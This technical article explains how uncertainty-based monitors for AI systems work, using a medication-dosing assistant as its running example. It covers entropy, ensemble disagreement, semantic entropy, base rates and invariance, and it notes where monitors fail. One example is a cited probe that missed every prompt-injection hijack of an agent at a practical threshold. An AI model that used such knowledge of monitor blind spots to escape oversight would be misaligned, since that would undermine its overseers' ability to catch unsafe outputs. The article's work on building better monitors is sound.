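# Separating safety-relevant uncertainty from harmless variation in model-based monitors

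## What these monitors measure and why harmless variation sets them off

A monitor scores each input, output or episode of an AI system, called the monitored model, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Operators use monitors because they cannot read everything a deployed model writes, and because training does not remove every unsafe output. Many monitors score uncertainty by measuring how much the answers vary when the same question is asked again, how far several models disagree, or whether rewording the question changes the answer. The reasoning is that a model with no settled answer will tend to give inconsistent ones. But answers also vary for reasons unrelated to safety, and a model can make the same dangerous mistake in identical words each time it is asked.

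Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe one of the simplest monitor designs. A second model rates the output of a large language model (LLM) as it appears, and an alarm goes off the first time the rating drops below a fixed threshold. The operator decides whether the alarm halts the output, passes it to a stronger checker, or brings in a human reviewer. Low ratings raise the alarm because the rating measures safety, whereas a monitor that uses an uncertainty score raises it on high values.

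Suppose a language model is used as a medication assistant, reading a short description of a patient and replying with a drug and a dose. If we ask it the same question ten times, its replies may differ in wording, drug or dose. Suppose also that drugs A and B would work equally well for this patient, that each has only one correct dose, and that only a wrong dose can do harm. A good monitor would ignore differences in wording and the choice between A and B, and would raise an alarm when the dose is at risk of being wrong.

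### Three signals

The easiest signal to obtain is the spread of sampled answers. A language model builds its reply by drawing each next word or word fragment (a token) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a family of methods based on the intuition that inconsistent responses to one prompt indicate higher uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, applies this idea to what the group calls confabulation, where a model makes something up for no particular reason and makes up something else on the next try. If the assistant gives a dose of 50 mg, then 500 mg, then 5 mg, it is probably guessing. The group reports that about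 five samples are enough.

Disagreement between models takes more work to measure. An engineer trains several models separately, or takes several existing ones, gives them all the same input and compares their predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list the simplest measure, which is the probability that two members of the group predict different things, averaged over all pairs. They point out that it treats all disagreements equally. This is a defect for the medication assistant, because two models that name different acceptable drugs add as much to the score as two that name different doses of the same drug.

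The remaining signal is whether the answer changes when the question is rephrased. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions, discarded paraphrases whose meaning had drifted, and switched off random sampling so that only the wording could change the answer. They tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 plus open models of up to 32 billion parameters, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Average accuracy usually shifted by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results, such as a correct answer to one phrasing and an incorrect answer to another. Faghih and colleagues chose questions with one right answer, and they accept that variation can be fine, even desirable, in summaries and creative writing. A medication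 question combines both kinds of task, because the dose has one right answer but the phrasing and the choice between A and B can vary as they would in open-ended writing.

### Entropy, and why it ranks the cases badly

The usual way to turn a spread of answers into a number is entropy. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in units of bits. It is zero when one answer always comes up, 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, and $\log_2 n$ bits when $n$ answers are equally likely. The table applies it to five invented runs of the medication assistant, with ten samples each. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match word for word, and in every run except the one about wording the phrasing stays fixed.

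| Ten sampled replies | Entropy | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct advice in ten different wordings | 3.32 bits | No |
| Drug A five times and drug B five times, correct doses | 1.00 bit | No |
| Drug A at the correct 50 mg, ten times | 0 bits | No |
| Drug A at 50 mg nine times, at 500 mg once | 0.47 bits | Yes |
| Drug A at 500 mg, ten times | 0 bits | Yes |

A safety monitor should rank these runs in nearly the opposite order. Harmless variation raises the score, so a threshold of 0.4 bits that catches the single tenfold overdose also raises an alarm over the ten wordings and the two acceptable drugs. The repeated overdose is the most dangerous of the five runs, but it scores zero, the same as the repeated correct dose, so no threshold can separate them.

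OATML reports that researchers had already tried plain entropy over a model's outputs and that it "doesn't work that well". The group explains that this entropy can be high either because a model words one answer in many ways or because it gives many different answers. Its method, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. This would reduce the run with ten wordings to zero but leave the two-drug run at 1 bit, because A and B are different answers. It would not help with the repeated overdose. The group says the method will not catch a model that has learned wrong facts in training.

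### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers have older terms for harmless variation and variation that points to ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains even for a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more knowledge would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would remove only the doubt about the word.

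In language, aleatoric uncertainty includes more than chance. Kang and colleagues also count cases where several responses are equally valid, and *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) adds that a model that has learned an answer may still phrase it correctly in several ways. The assistant's uncertainty between A and B is therefore aleatoric, while its uncertainty about a dose it never learned is epistemic. The obvious proposal is to build the monitor on the epistemic part alone.

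Entropy by itself cannot do this, since both kinds of uncertainty raise it. A group of models, called an ensemble, offers a way to pull them apart. Let each of $M$ models give its own probabilities $p_m$ for the possible answers, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of those probabilities. The mutual information of the ensemble is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

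$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose both models in an ensemble of two split evenly between drug A and drug B. The averaged prediction and each model's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference, which is the mutual information, is zero. If instead one model is certain of 50 mg and the other is certain of 500 mg, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit but each model's own prediction has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) interpret high mutual information as disagreement between individual settings of the model, each of which is confident while the ensemble as a whole is unsure.

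Houlsby and colleagues wanted to pick the training examples most worth labelling, which is different from detecting danger. The medication assistant shows the difference. If one model always outputs drug A and the other always outputs drug B, the mutual information is also 1 bit, although nobody is at risk. If both models assign probability 1 to 500 mg, the mutual information is zero.

Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention and say that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the information it receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly point out that overlap that looked irreducible may disappear when a new feature is added to the description of each case. For example, an assistant that never receives a patient's kidney function can't reliably predict some doses,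 however many records it trains on, but a single blood test would supply the missing information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) formalizes this sort of case, proving that no way of classifying uncertainty can, in general, make the epistemic part both equal the mutual information and be the part that vanishes with more training data. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) treat mutual information as an estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, and they warn that the estimate can be far off. For someone building a monitor, mutual information is therefore one more score to test, with no guarantee that it measures missing knowledge, let alone danger.

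### Counting the errors

A monitor can raise a false alarm on a harmless case or miss a dangerous one. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that do not, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. For a given score, a more sensitive threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

A better score lets a monitor catch more errors at the same false alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for spotting wrong solutions to maths problems by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. One came from a separate model trained to check each step of a solution. The other was the lowest probability Mistral had given to any token in the step, an uncertainty signal that takes almost no extra computation. With the tolerated false alarm rate near 30%, the step checker flagged more than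 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities flagged about half.

Researchers often summarize the whole trade-off with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The runs in the table give six pairs of one dangerous and one harmless run. The single overdose scores higher than the repeated correct dose, which counts as 1. The repeated overdose ties with the repeated correct dose, which counts as half. In the other four pairs, the harmless run scores higher. Plain entropy's AUROC on these invented runs is therefore 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25, which is worse than chance.

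A high AUROC doesn't prove that a monitor is usable either. AUROC averages over all pairs of unsafe and harmless cases, but an operator has to pick one threshold, usually one that only a few harmless cases exceed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activations and predicts whether instructions planted in a tool's output will hijack it. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao treats this result as thinly supported because it fell short of the minimum of 40 such cases set in advance, though missing all 38 is hard to explain by chance.

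### Why rare danger makes false alarms so costly

A false alarm rate of even 5% can be far too high when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the medication assistant handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 90 of the dangerous requests and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only about 1.8% of the 5,085 alarms are real, so a pharmacist who checks them all will read about 56 requests for every dangerous one.

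The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, needs only the share of cases that are dangerous ($p$), the detection rate ($D$) and the false alarm rate ($F$):

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

When $p$ is tiny, harmless cases dominate the sum. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for systems that monitor computers for break-ins. Axelsson considered a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and raised one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring them.

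In a real AI product, danger can be rarer than the one request in 1,000 assumed for the medication assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the medication example's detection and false alarm rates, about 0.9% of alarms would be real if danger appeared in 0.05% of messages, and about 0.2% if it appeared in 0.01%. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

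Catching all 100 dangerous requests instead of 90 would raise the medication monitor's share of real alarms only from 1.8% to just under 2%. At the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. How hard that is depends on what causes the false alarms. Suppose 4,500 of the 4,995 came from changes of wording and from the choice between drugs A and B. A score that ignored those two things and still caught the same 90 dangerous requests would leave 495 false alarms, and about 15% of alarms would be real.

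## Deciding which differences the monitor should respond to

In the medication example, most false alarms came from changes in wording and from the choice between drugs A and B. Before an engineer can build a score that ignores these differences, someone has to decide that they are harmless and that a change in dose is not. This decision comes before the choice of signal, because entropy, ensemble disagreement and consistency checks all need a rule for when two answers count as different.

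The table labels each factor in the medication assistant example "must ignore" if it is a nuisance factor or "must react to" if it is relevant. The correct dose of drug A is still 50 mg, and we assume that the correct dose of drug B is 20 mg. Reacting means that the monitor's score must be free to change with the factor, not necessarily that the monitor raises an alarm. For example, the score should change if the patient weighs 20 kg instead of 70 kg and the assistant still recommends 50 mg.

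| Factor | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the reply, when the instructions stay the same | Must ignore | The patient takes the same medicine |
| Drug A or drug B, each at its own correct dose | Must ignore | Both work equally well for this patient |
| Order of the facts in the patient description, or a fact that appears twice | Must ignore | The information is the same |
| Size of the dose, including the unit and the decimal point | Must react to | A wrong dose can do harm |
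| Concentration of a liquid medicine | Must react to | The same volume can contain several times as much drug |
| Patient's weight, age or kidney function | Must react to | One patient's correct dose can be another's overdose |
| Patient's gender | Not known | It makes no difference to many prescriptions, but pregnancy can |
| Anxious or hesitant tone | Not known | "Maybe" can be a habit of speech or a real doubt about a symptom |
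| Full notes or a summary | Not known | A summary can leave out a fact on which the dose depends |

*Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives reasons for several of the "must react to" rows. Children's doses depend on weight, body surface area, age or condition, and a misplaced decimal point can cause a tenfold error. Paracetamol drops may contain five times as much drug per millilitre as the syrup. Number formatting can also affect the dose. The expert standards for dosing devices in *Quality of measuring devices enclosed with paediatric oral liquid dosage forms* advise against zeros after a decimal point, because someone who misses the point in "5.0 mL" will measure out 50 mL. A monitor that standardises number formats before comparing replies would erase the difference between "5 mL" and "5.0 mL".

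The marks apply to the monitor, and the monitored model may not follow them. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), adding repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of diagnoses. The monitor should ignore the added text but respond if a dose changes because of it. A model can also fail to change its answer when it should, and the monitor should then treat the unchanged answer as a warning sign. *DeVisE* (2025) altered vital signs in patient notes, and medical language models barely responded when the notes were in their original form.

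The "not known" rows need evidence from people who understand the task. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patient cases with a different gender or tone, then asked physicians and five older language models whether each patient needed a visit, needed a test or could manage at home. They first removed cases with gender-related terms, because swapping the gender there could change the clinical facts. When the tone was more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points from a baseline of 91.7%. To check that the rewriting had not altered anything clinical, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, and the models' accuracy still fell. But they warn that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict does not prove the two versions are clinically equivalent. Choosing a dose takes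 finer judgement than answering yes or no, so tone stays in the "not known" rows until a pharmacist has checked it.

Changes in format are riskier to treat as harmless. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that medical students recommended fewer tests and more self-care when they read an AI-written summary or a simulated conversation instead of the original case. The language models' decisions did not show this shift. Such rewriting can hide or understate clinical facts, so a monitor that treats the full notes and the summary as interchangeable may miss a loss of information.

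### Three ways to make the table precise

For the rows about replies, the natural formal tool is an equivalence relation. It sorts replies into groups so that every reply belongs to exactly one group, and replies in the same group count as the same. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, define the groups with a function $g$ that turns a text $s$ into the part that matters for the task, such as a number, a label or a set of answers. The probability of a group is the total probability of all the texts in it:

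$$p(\ell \mid x) = \sum_{s:\, g(s) = \ell} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\ell$ is the value that $g$ returns. Tomov and colleagues also choose a measure of how much two values differ, which can assign numerical weights to different mistakes.

Choosing $g$ takes care even in the medication example. If $g$ returns the drug and the dose, it still separates A from B, as semantic entropy does. If it returns only the dose, it groups 50 mg of A with 50 mg of B, which is two and a half times too much. Counting replies as the same whenever they name different drugs, and comparing doses only when the drug is the same, doesn't give an equivalence relation. The correct 50 mg of A would match 20 mg of B, which would match 500 mg of A, so the correct dose and the overdose would end up in one group. Dividing each dose by the drug's usual adult dose works better. If the usual doses are 50 mg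 of A and 20 mg of B, both correct replies give 1 and 500 mg of A gives 10. Even this would cause false alarms for a patient who needs half the usual dose of A and the full dose of B.

Tone and weight belong to the patient description, so a relation on replies does not cover them. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a definition that does. Let $Z$ be the factor to ignore, such as tone, and let $X(z)$ be the case as it would have read if the tone had been $z$ and nothing else had interfered. A score $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

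$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

except on cases that have probability zero. In effect, this groups all the versions of a case that differ through tone and requires one score for the whole group. It requires nothing of the scores in different groups, so a monitor that gives every case a score of zero passes. Veitch and colleagues ran into this problem when they penalized a text classifier too heavily for depending on words such as "not", and it began to give the same answer to every input.

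Ordinary logs do not contain the same message in a calm and an anxious version, so Veitch and colleagues derive weaker conditions that an engineer can test on logs. The right condition depends on what causes what. Suppose a monitor should flag seriously ill patients, and hospital patients are sicker and have more formal notes than people who write from home. A monitor that ignores formality will still score formal notes higher on average, because more of those patients are seriously ill. The right test compares formal and casual notes among equally ill patients. In other settings, such as predicting whether shoppers will find a review helpful, the right test may compare all the scores without grouping them by outcome. When Veitch and colleagues enforced the wrong condition on a set of product reviews, the classifier became more sensitive to the factor they wanted it to ignore. Passing the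 right test is necessary for invariance but does not prove it.

Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic shopper may write a more detailed and therefore more helpful review, but a classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm must also ignore that detail. Similarly, an anxious patient may mention more symptoms. The engineer has to decide whether the nuisance factor is anxiety with all its effects, or only the anxious phrasing of a fixed list of symptoms. For the medication assistant, it should be only the phrasing. Veitch and colleagues call the choice of which associations to reject "a problem-specific judgement".

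Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, start instead from what a model should keep. Applied to a monitor, let $x$ be the case, $y$ the risk and $z$ the summary of the case from which the monitor computes its score. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. The summary is sufficient if $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$, so that it keeps everything the case reveals about the risk. It is minimal if no other sufficient summary keeps less information about the case. A nuisance $n$ affects the case but has $I(n;y) = 0$. For a sufficient summary, Achille and Soatto prove that

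$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

A sufficient summary contains all $I(x;y)$ bits of information that the case $x$ provides about the risk $y$, so only the summary's remaining bits can be about a nuisance that is independent of the risk. Suppose each case has three independent, evenly split features: whether the dose is wrong, whether the drug is A or B, and whether the message is anxious. The case then contains 3 bits, of which 1 concerns the risk. A summary that keeps all three features can contain up to 2 bits about nuisances. Dropping the tone lowers the limit to 1 bit. Keeping only whether the dose is wrong lowers it to zero, which makes the summary invariant to both drug and tone.

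The bound assumes that the summary is sufficient, that the nuisance influences the summary only through the case, and that the nuisance is statistically independent of the risk. The independence assumption is the easiest to violate. If the assistant makes more dosing mistakes with drug B, the drug's name is evidence about the risk and no longer counts as a nuisance in this sense. Counterfactual invariance allows for such an association because it is defined by the effect of changing a factor, regardless of what that factor predicts.

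The three approaches agree when nuisance factors provide no evidence about danger. If an engineer also knew the exact probability of danger in every case, grouping cases by that probability would give an equivalence relation. A case's group would be a sufficient and minimal summary of it, and a score based on the group would not change with any nuisance factor. But an engineer who knew those probabilities would already have an ideal monitor, so in practice the formal versions help check a specification but do not produce one.

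They also depend on the choice of $y$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that an agent needs in order to choose between safe actions. For example, if $y$ is whether the assistant names an acceptable drug, a minimal sufficient summary can omit the dose.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

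One shortcut is to use the training data to define what matters and raise an alarm on every out-of-distribution input. Researchers divide these inputs into covariate and semantic shifts, according to what happens to the correct label. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines a covariate shift as a change in the inputs that preserves the relation between input and label, so that $P_{\text{train}}(x) \ne P_{\text{test}}(x)$ but $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. A semantic shift introduces classes that were not in the training data. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, a photo of a cat in fog is a covariate shift and a photo of an aeroplane is a semantic shift.

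Whether a shift preserves labels or introduces a new class does not determine whether it is dangerous. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test images in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. Brightening an image doesn't change its correct label, but a system that acts on the wrong label may do damage. A question about a newly approved drug introduces a new class, but it does no harm if the assistant passes it to a pharmacist. The repeated tenfold overdose could come in reply to a familiar question.

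Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should target inputs that the monitored model gets wrong, whether or not they resemble its training data. This is a better target than unfamiliarity, but it still includes harmless mistakes.

Existing detectors confuse these categories in practice. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that methods for detecting new classes rely heavily on covariate shift and easily misidentify altered images of familiar things as new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines a case like that of drugs A and B, in which ordinary images contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. Classifiers were unusually uncertain about these images, and uncertainty scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

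A designer may also have to choose between detecting a shift and maintaining accuracy under it. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, its accuracy under label-preserving shifts fell by more than 10%.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle relevance

A large set of logs is not enough for an algorithm to discover the factors by itself, leaving people only to mark each one. This goal is called unsupervised disentanglement, which means learning, without labels, a representation in which each underlying factor has its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

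Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors, with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. It states that infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution of the factors exactly as it was, while making every new factor depend on every old one. Two factors are enough to show the problem. Let $z_1$ be the dose error and $z_2$ the formality of the message, both following the same standard bell curve, and define

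$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can recover the old ones. The same logs could therefore have come from $z_1$ and $z_2$ or from $u_1$ and $u_2$, and no amount of data would show which. Suppose an engineer uses the $u$ factors and tells the monitor to ignore $u_2$, treating it as style. A large dose error in a very informal message, with $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = -2$, gives $u_1 = 0$, the same value as a case with no dose error and average formality.

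The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating the data, so disentanglement may still work in practice if real data has structure that a method can exploit with a well-chosen assumption. The theorem also does not rule out learning from labels. It covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 models trained with six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the study found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. For a monitor, useful supervision could come from records of actual harm or from pairs of cases that differ in one known factor.

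Even if the factors were perfectly separated, someone would still have to mark which ones the monitor should respond to. A hospital worried about overdoses and an insurer worried about costs could start from identical logs, and the insurer would care a great deal about the choice between A and B if one were expensive. Knowing where a difference came from doesn't help with the marking either. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in a language model's answers to the input, the model's parameters, its token probabilities and how it picks tokens, but a wrong dose can arise at any of these points.

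### The target and the response

A monitor may target harmful requests, harmful outputs or wrong answers, and an exchange often contains one of these without another. If someone asks how much of drug A would kill a relative and the assistant declines, only the request is harmful. The output is the harmful part if a parent asks an ordinary question and the assistant recommends a tenfold overdose. A wrong answer about the colour of a tablet will usually hurt nobody, while a correct answer about a lethal dose might. A monitor for harmful requests has to react to signs of the user's intent, which a monitor for wrong answers must ignore because the lethal dose is the same whatever the motive for asking.

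The marks also depend on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant declines to answer, any serious risk of a wrong dose justifies an alarm, whatever the cause. If it asks for clarification instead, the monitor should respond when doses vary because the description omits the patient's weight, but not when they vary because the model never learned about the drug, since the patient can't supply that knowledge.

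Suppose instead that the assistant orders medicines itself and an alarm stops the order. If it ordered drug A yesterday and orders drug B today, the patient may take both. The monitor must now respond to the choice between A and B, which it must ignore when the assistant only gives advice.

Wang and colleagues define a decision-critical error as one that changes a safety-relevant part of a decision, such as which plans are feasible or which action the system selects, so the same error can be critical for one task and irrelevant to another. The triage experiment in *Sense and Sensitivity* found effects that varied widely by question. On the cases where physicians did not change their judgments, the changes of gender and tone lowered DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on whether patients could manage at home, 12.5 points on whether they needed a visit, and 19.5 points on whether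 they needed a test or referral. An engineer who checked only the question about managing at home would have concluded that such changes had almost no effect on the model.

### Factors nobody listed

No factor table will be complete. The table for the medication assistant, for instance, has no row for how often the patient should take the drug. Veitch and colleagues call listing all the hidden variables behind a text "a herculean task". Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions in which a system will operate.

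The way the engineer writes the function $g$ determines how the monitor treats a missing factor. If $g$ extracts the drug and the dose and discards the rest, "50 mg once a day" and "50 mg once an hour" fall into the same group, and the monitor ignores a dangerous difference. If $g$ removes only the listed nuisance factors, the two replies stay in separate groups. The second approach is the safer default because its mistakes are easier to find. If the monitor wrongly reacts to a factor, a reviewer who reads the false alarms can add the missing row, but if it wrongly ignores one, nobody may notice the misses until a patient comes to harm.

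The drawback is more alarms. One compromise is to send differences that don't match any row to an automatic check before they reach a pharmacist.

Adding a catch-all category for everything unfamiliar is less promising. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognized bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The examples help only if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later, partly because features that help detect one kind may not help detect another. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, and add a row whenever they find a dangerous difference that the monitor ignored.

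## Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Semantic entropy depends on deciding which sampled answers mean the same thing. In the previous section's terms, the function $g$ returns a reply's meaning, and a language model decides when two meanings match. Farquhar and colleagues at OATML published the full method in *Nature* in 2024. The method has five steps when applied to the medication assistant.

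1. Ask the assistant the same question several times. OATML took ten samples at a temperature of 1, where temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens.
2. Give a second model two of the replies, together with the question, and ask whether one entails the other, meaning that if the one is true the other must be true as well. Then ask the same in the opposite direction.
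3. Put the two replies in one group if the answer is yes both times. A reply that matches no existing group starts a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If $x$ is the question and $C_i$ are the groups, the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

Many operators cannot see token probabilities. OATML offers them a discrete version that uses counts instead, giving a group with $n_i$ of the $M$ replies the probability $P(C_i \mid x) = n_i/M$. In OATML's tests, it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities. It also avoids having to choose how to handle long replies, which have low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. OATML corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities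 over the tokens, but concedes that the correction has little theoretical justification.

The second model needs the question because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, including the sampling and the comparisons. Some researchers avoid most of that computation by training a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations.

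### Ten samples from the medication assistant

Suppose a third drug, C, would also suit our patient. In ten replies the assistant names drug A four times, B three times and C three times, always at the correct dose and never in the same words twice. Grouping by meaning leaves three groups with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) = 1.09$$

The unit is now the nat, because the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A second patient needs drug D, whose correct dose is 500 mg. The assistant recommends 500 mg nine times and 5,000 mg once:

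$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.33$$

Grouping the replies by meaning removes the effect of wording. Without it, both runs would have an entropy of 2.30 nats if no two replies were worded alike. But the harmless run still scores more than three times as high as the dangerous one, so any threshold that flags the tenfold overdose also flags the choice among three good drugs. The harmless run's score of 1.09 would be the same if only drug A were suitable and the assistant were guessing.

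### How well it detects wrong answers

OATML tested the method on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. OATML withheld the passages that normally accompany some questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 graded a separate low-temperature answer to each question against the reference answer.

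Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for plain entropy over token sequences. A classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.687. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true, reached 0.698. These figures don't measure how well each score separates dangerous answers from harmless ones.

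Later results are less one-sided. *Kernel Language Entropy*, by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, tested 12 models on the same five question sets. Semantic entropy beat P(True) in only 57% of the 60 combinations of model and question set, which is not a significant difference. With Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the largest models tested, semantic entropy averaged 0.70 and P(True) averaged 0.77. OATML had suggested that P(True) might become more competitive as models improve.

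The closest test to the medication example is a clinical evaluation from Oxford, in which GPT-4o answered 1,670 questions from the membership exams for British obstetricians and gynaecologists, ten times each. Semantic entropy separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text was under the model. Specialists graded the answers to 105 of the questions, and on those semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.97. The sample is small, and better grading may partly explain the higher score. Clustering succeeded on only 30% of the questions, although the semantic entropy scores remained informative when it was incomplete.

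### Where the grouping goes wrong

Merging replies can only lower the entropy, so the entailment test inflates it by separating replies with the same meaning and deflates it by merging replies with different meanings.

Needless splits often occur because some answers give more detail than others. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not vice versa, so OATML's method put the replies in two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The medication assistant would cause the same error if it sometimes added "with food" to correct advice.

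Longer answers are more likely to be split into separate groups, because they have more places to differ. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. If all ten answers land in separate groups, the discrete score is always 2.30 nats, whether they differ in a detail or in everything.

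For whole paragraphs, OATML breaks the text into single factual claims. A language model writes six questions that each claim might answer. The monitored model then answers each question three more times, and the method averages the entropies across the six questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's short biographies of obscure people, 45 of them false, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

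The biographies needed a looser test, which counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This test would fix the BSkyB case, but it is risky for doses. Suppose one of ten replies is "take drug D", eight recommend 500 mg of it and one recommends 5,000 mg. Both doses entail the vague reply. The algorithm compares each new reply with only one member of each group, so if the vague reply comes first, the other nine join it and the score is zero. If a 500 mg reply comes first, the 5,000 mg reply contradicts it and forms its own group, and the score is 0.33. The strict test also puts the vague reply in its own group, which gives a score of 0.64.

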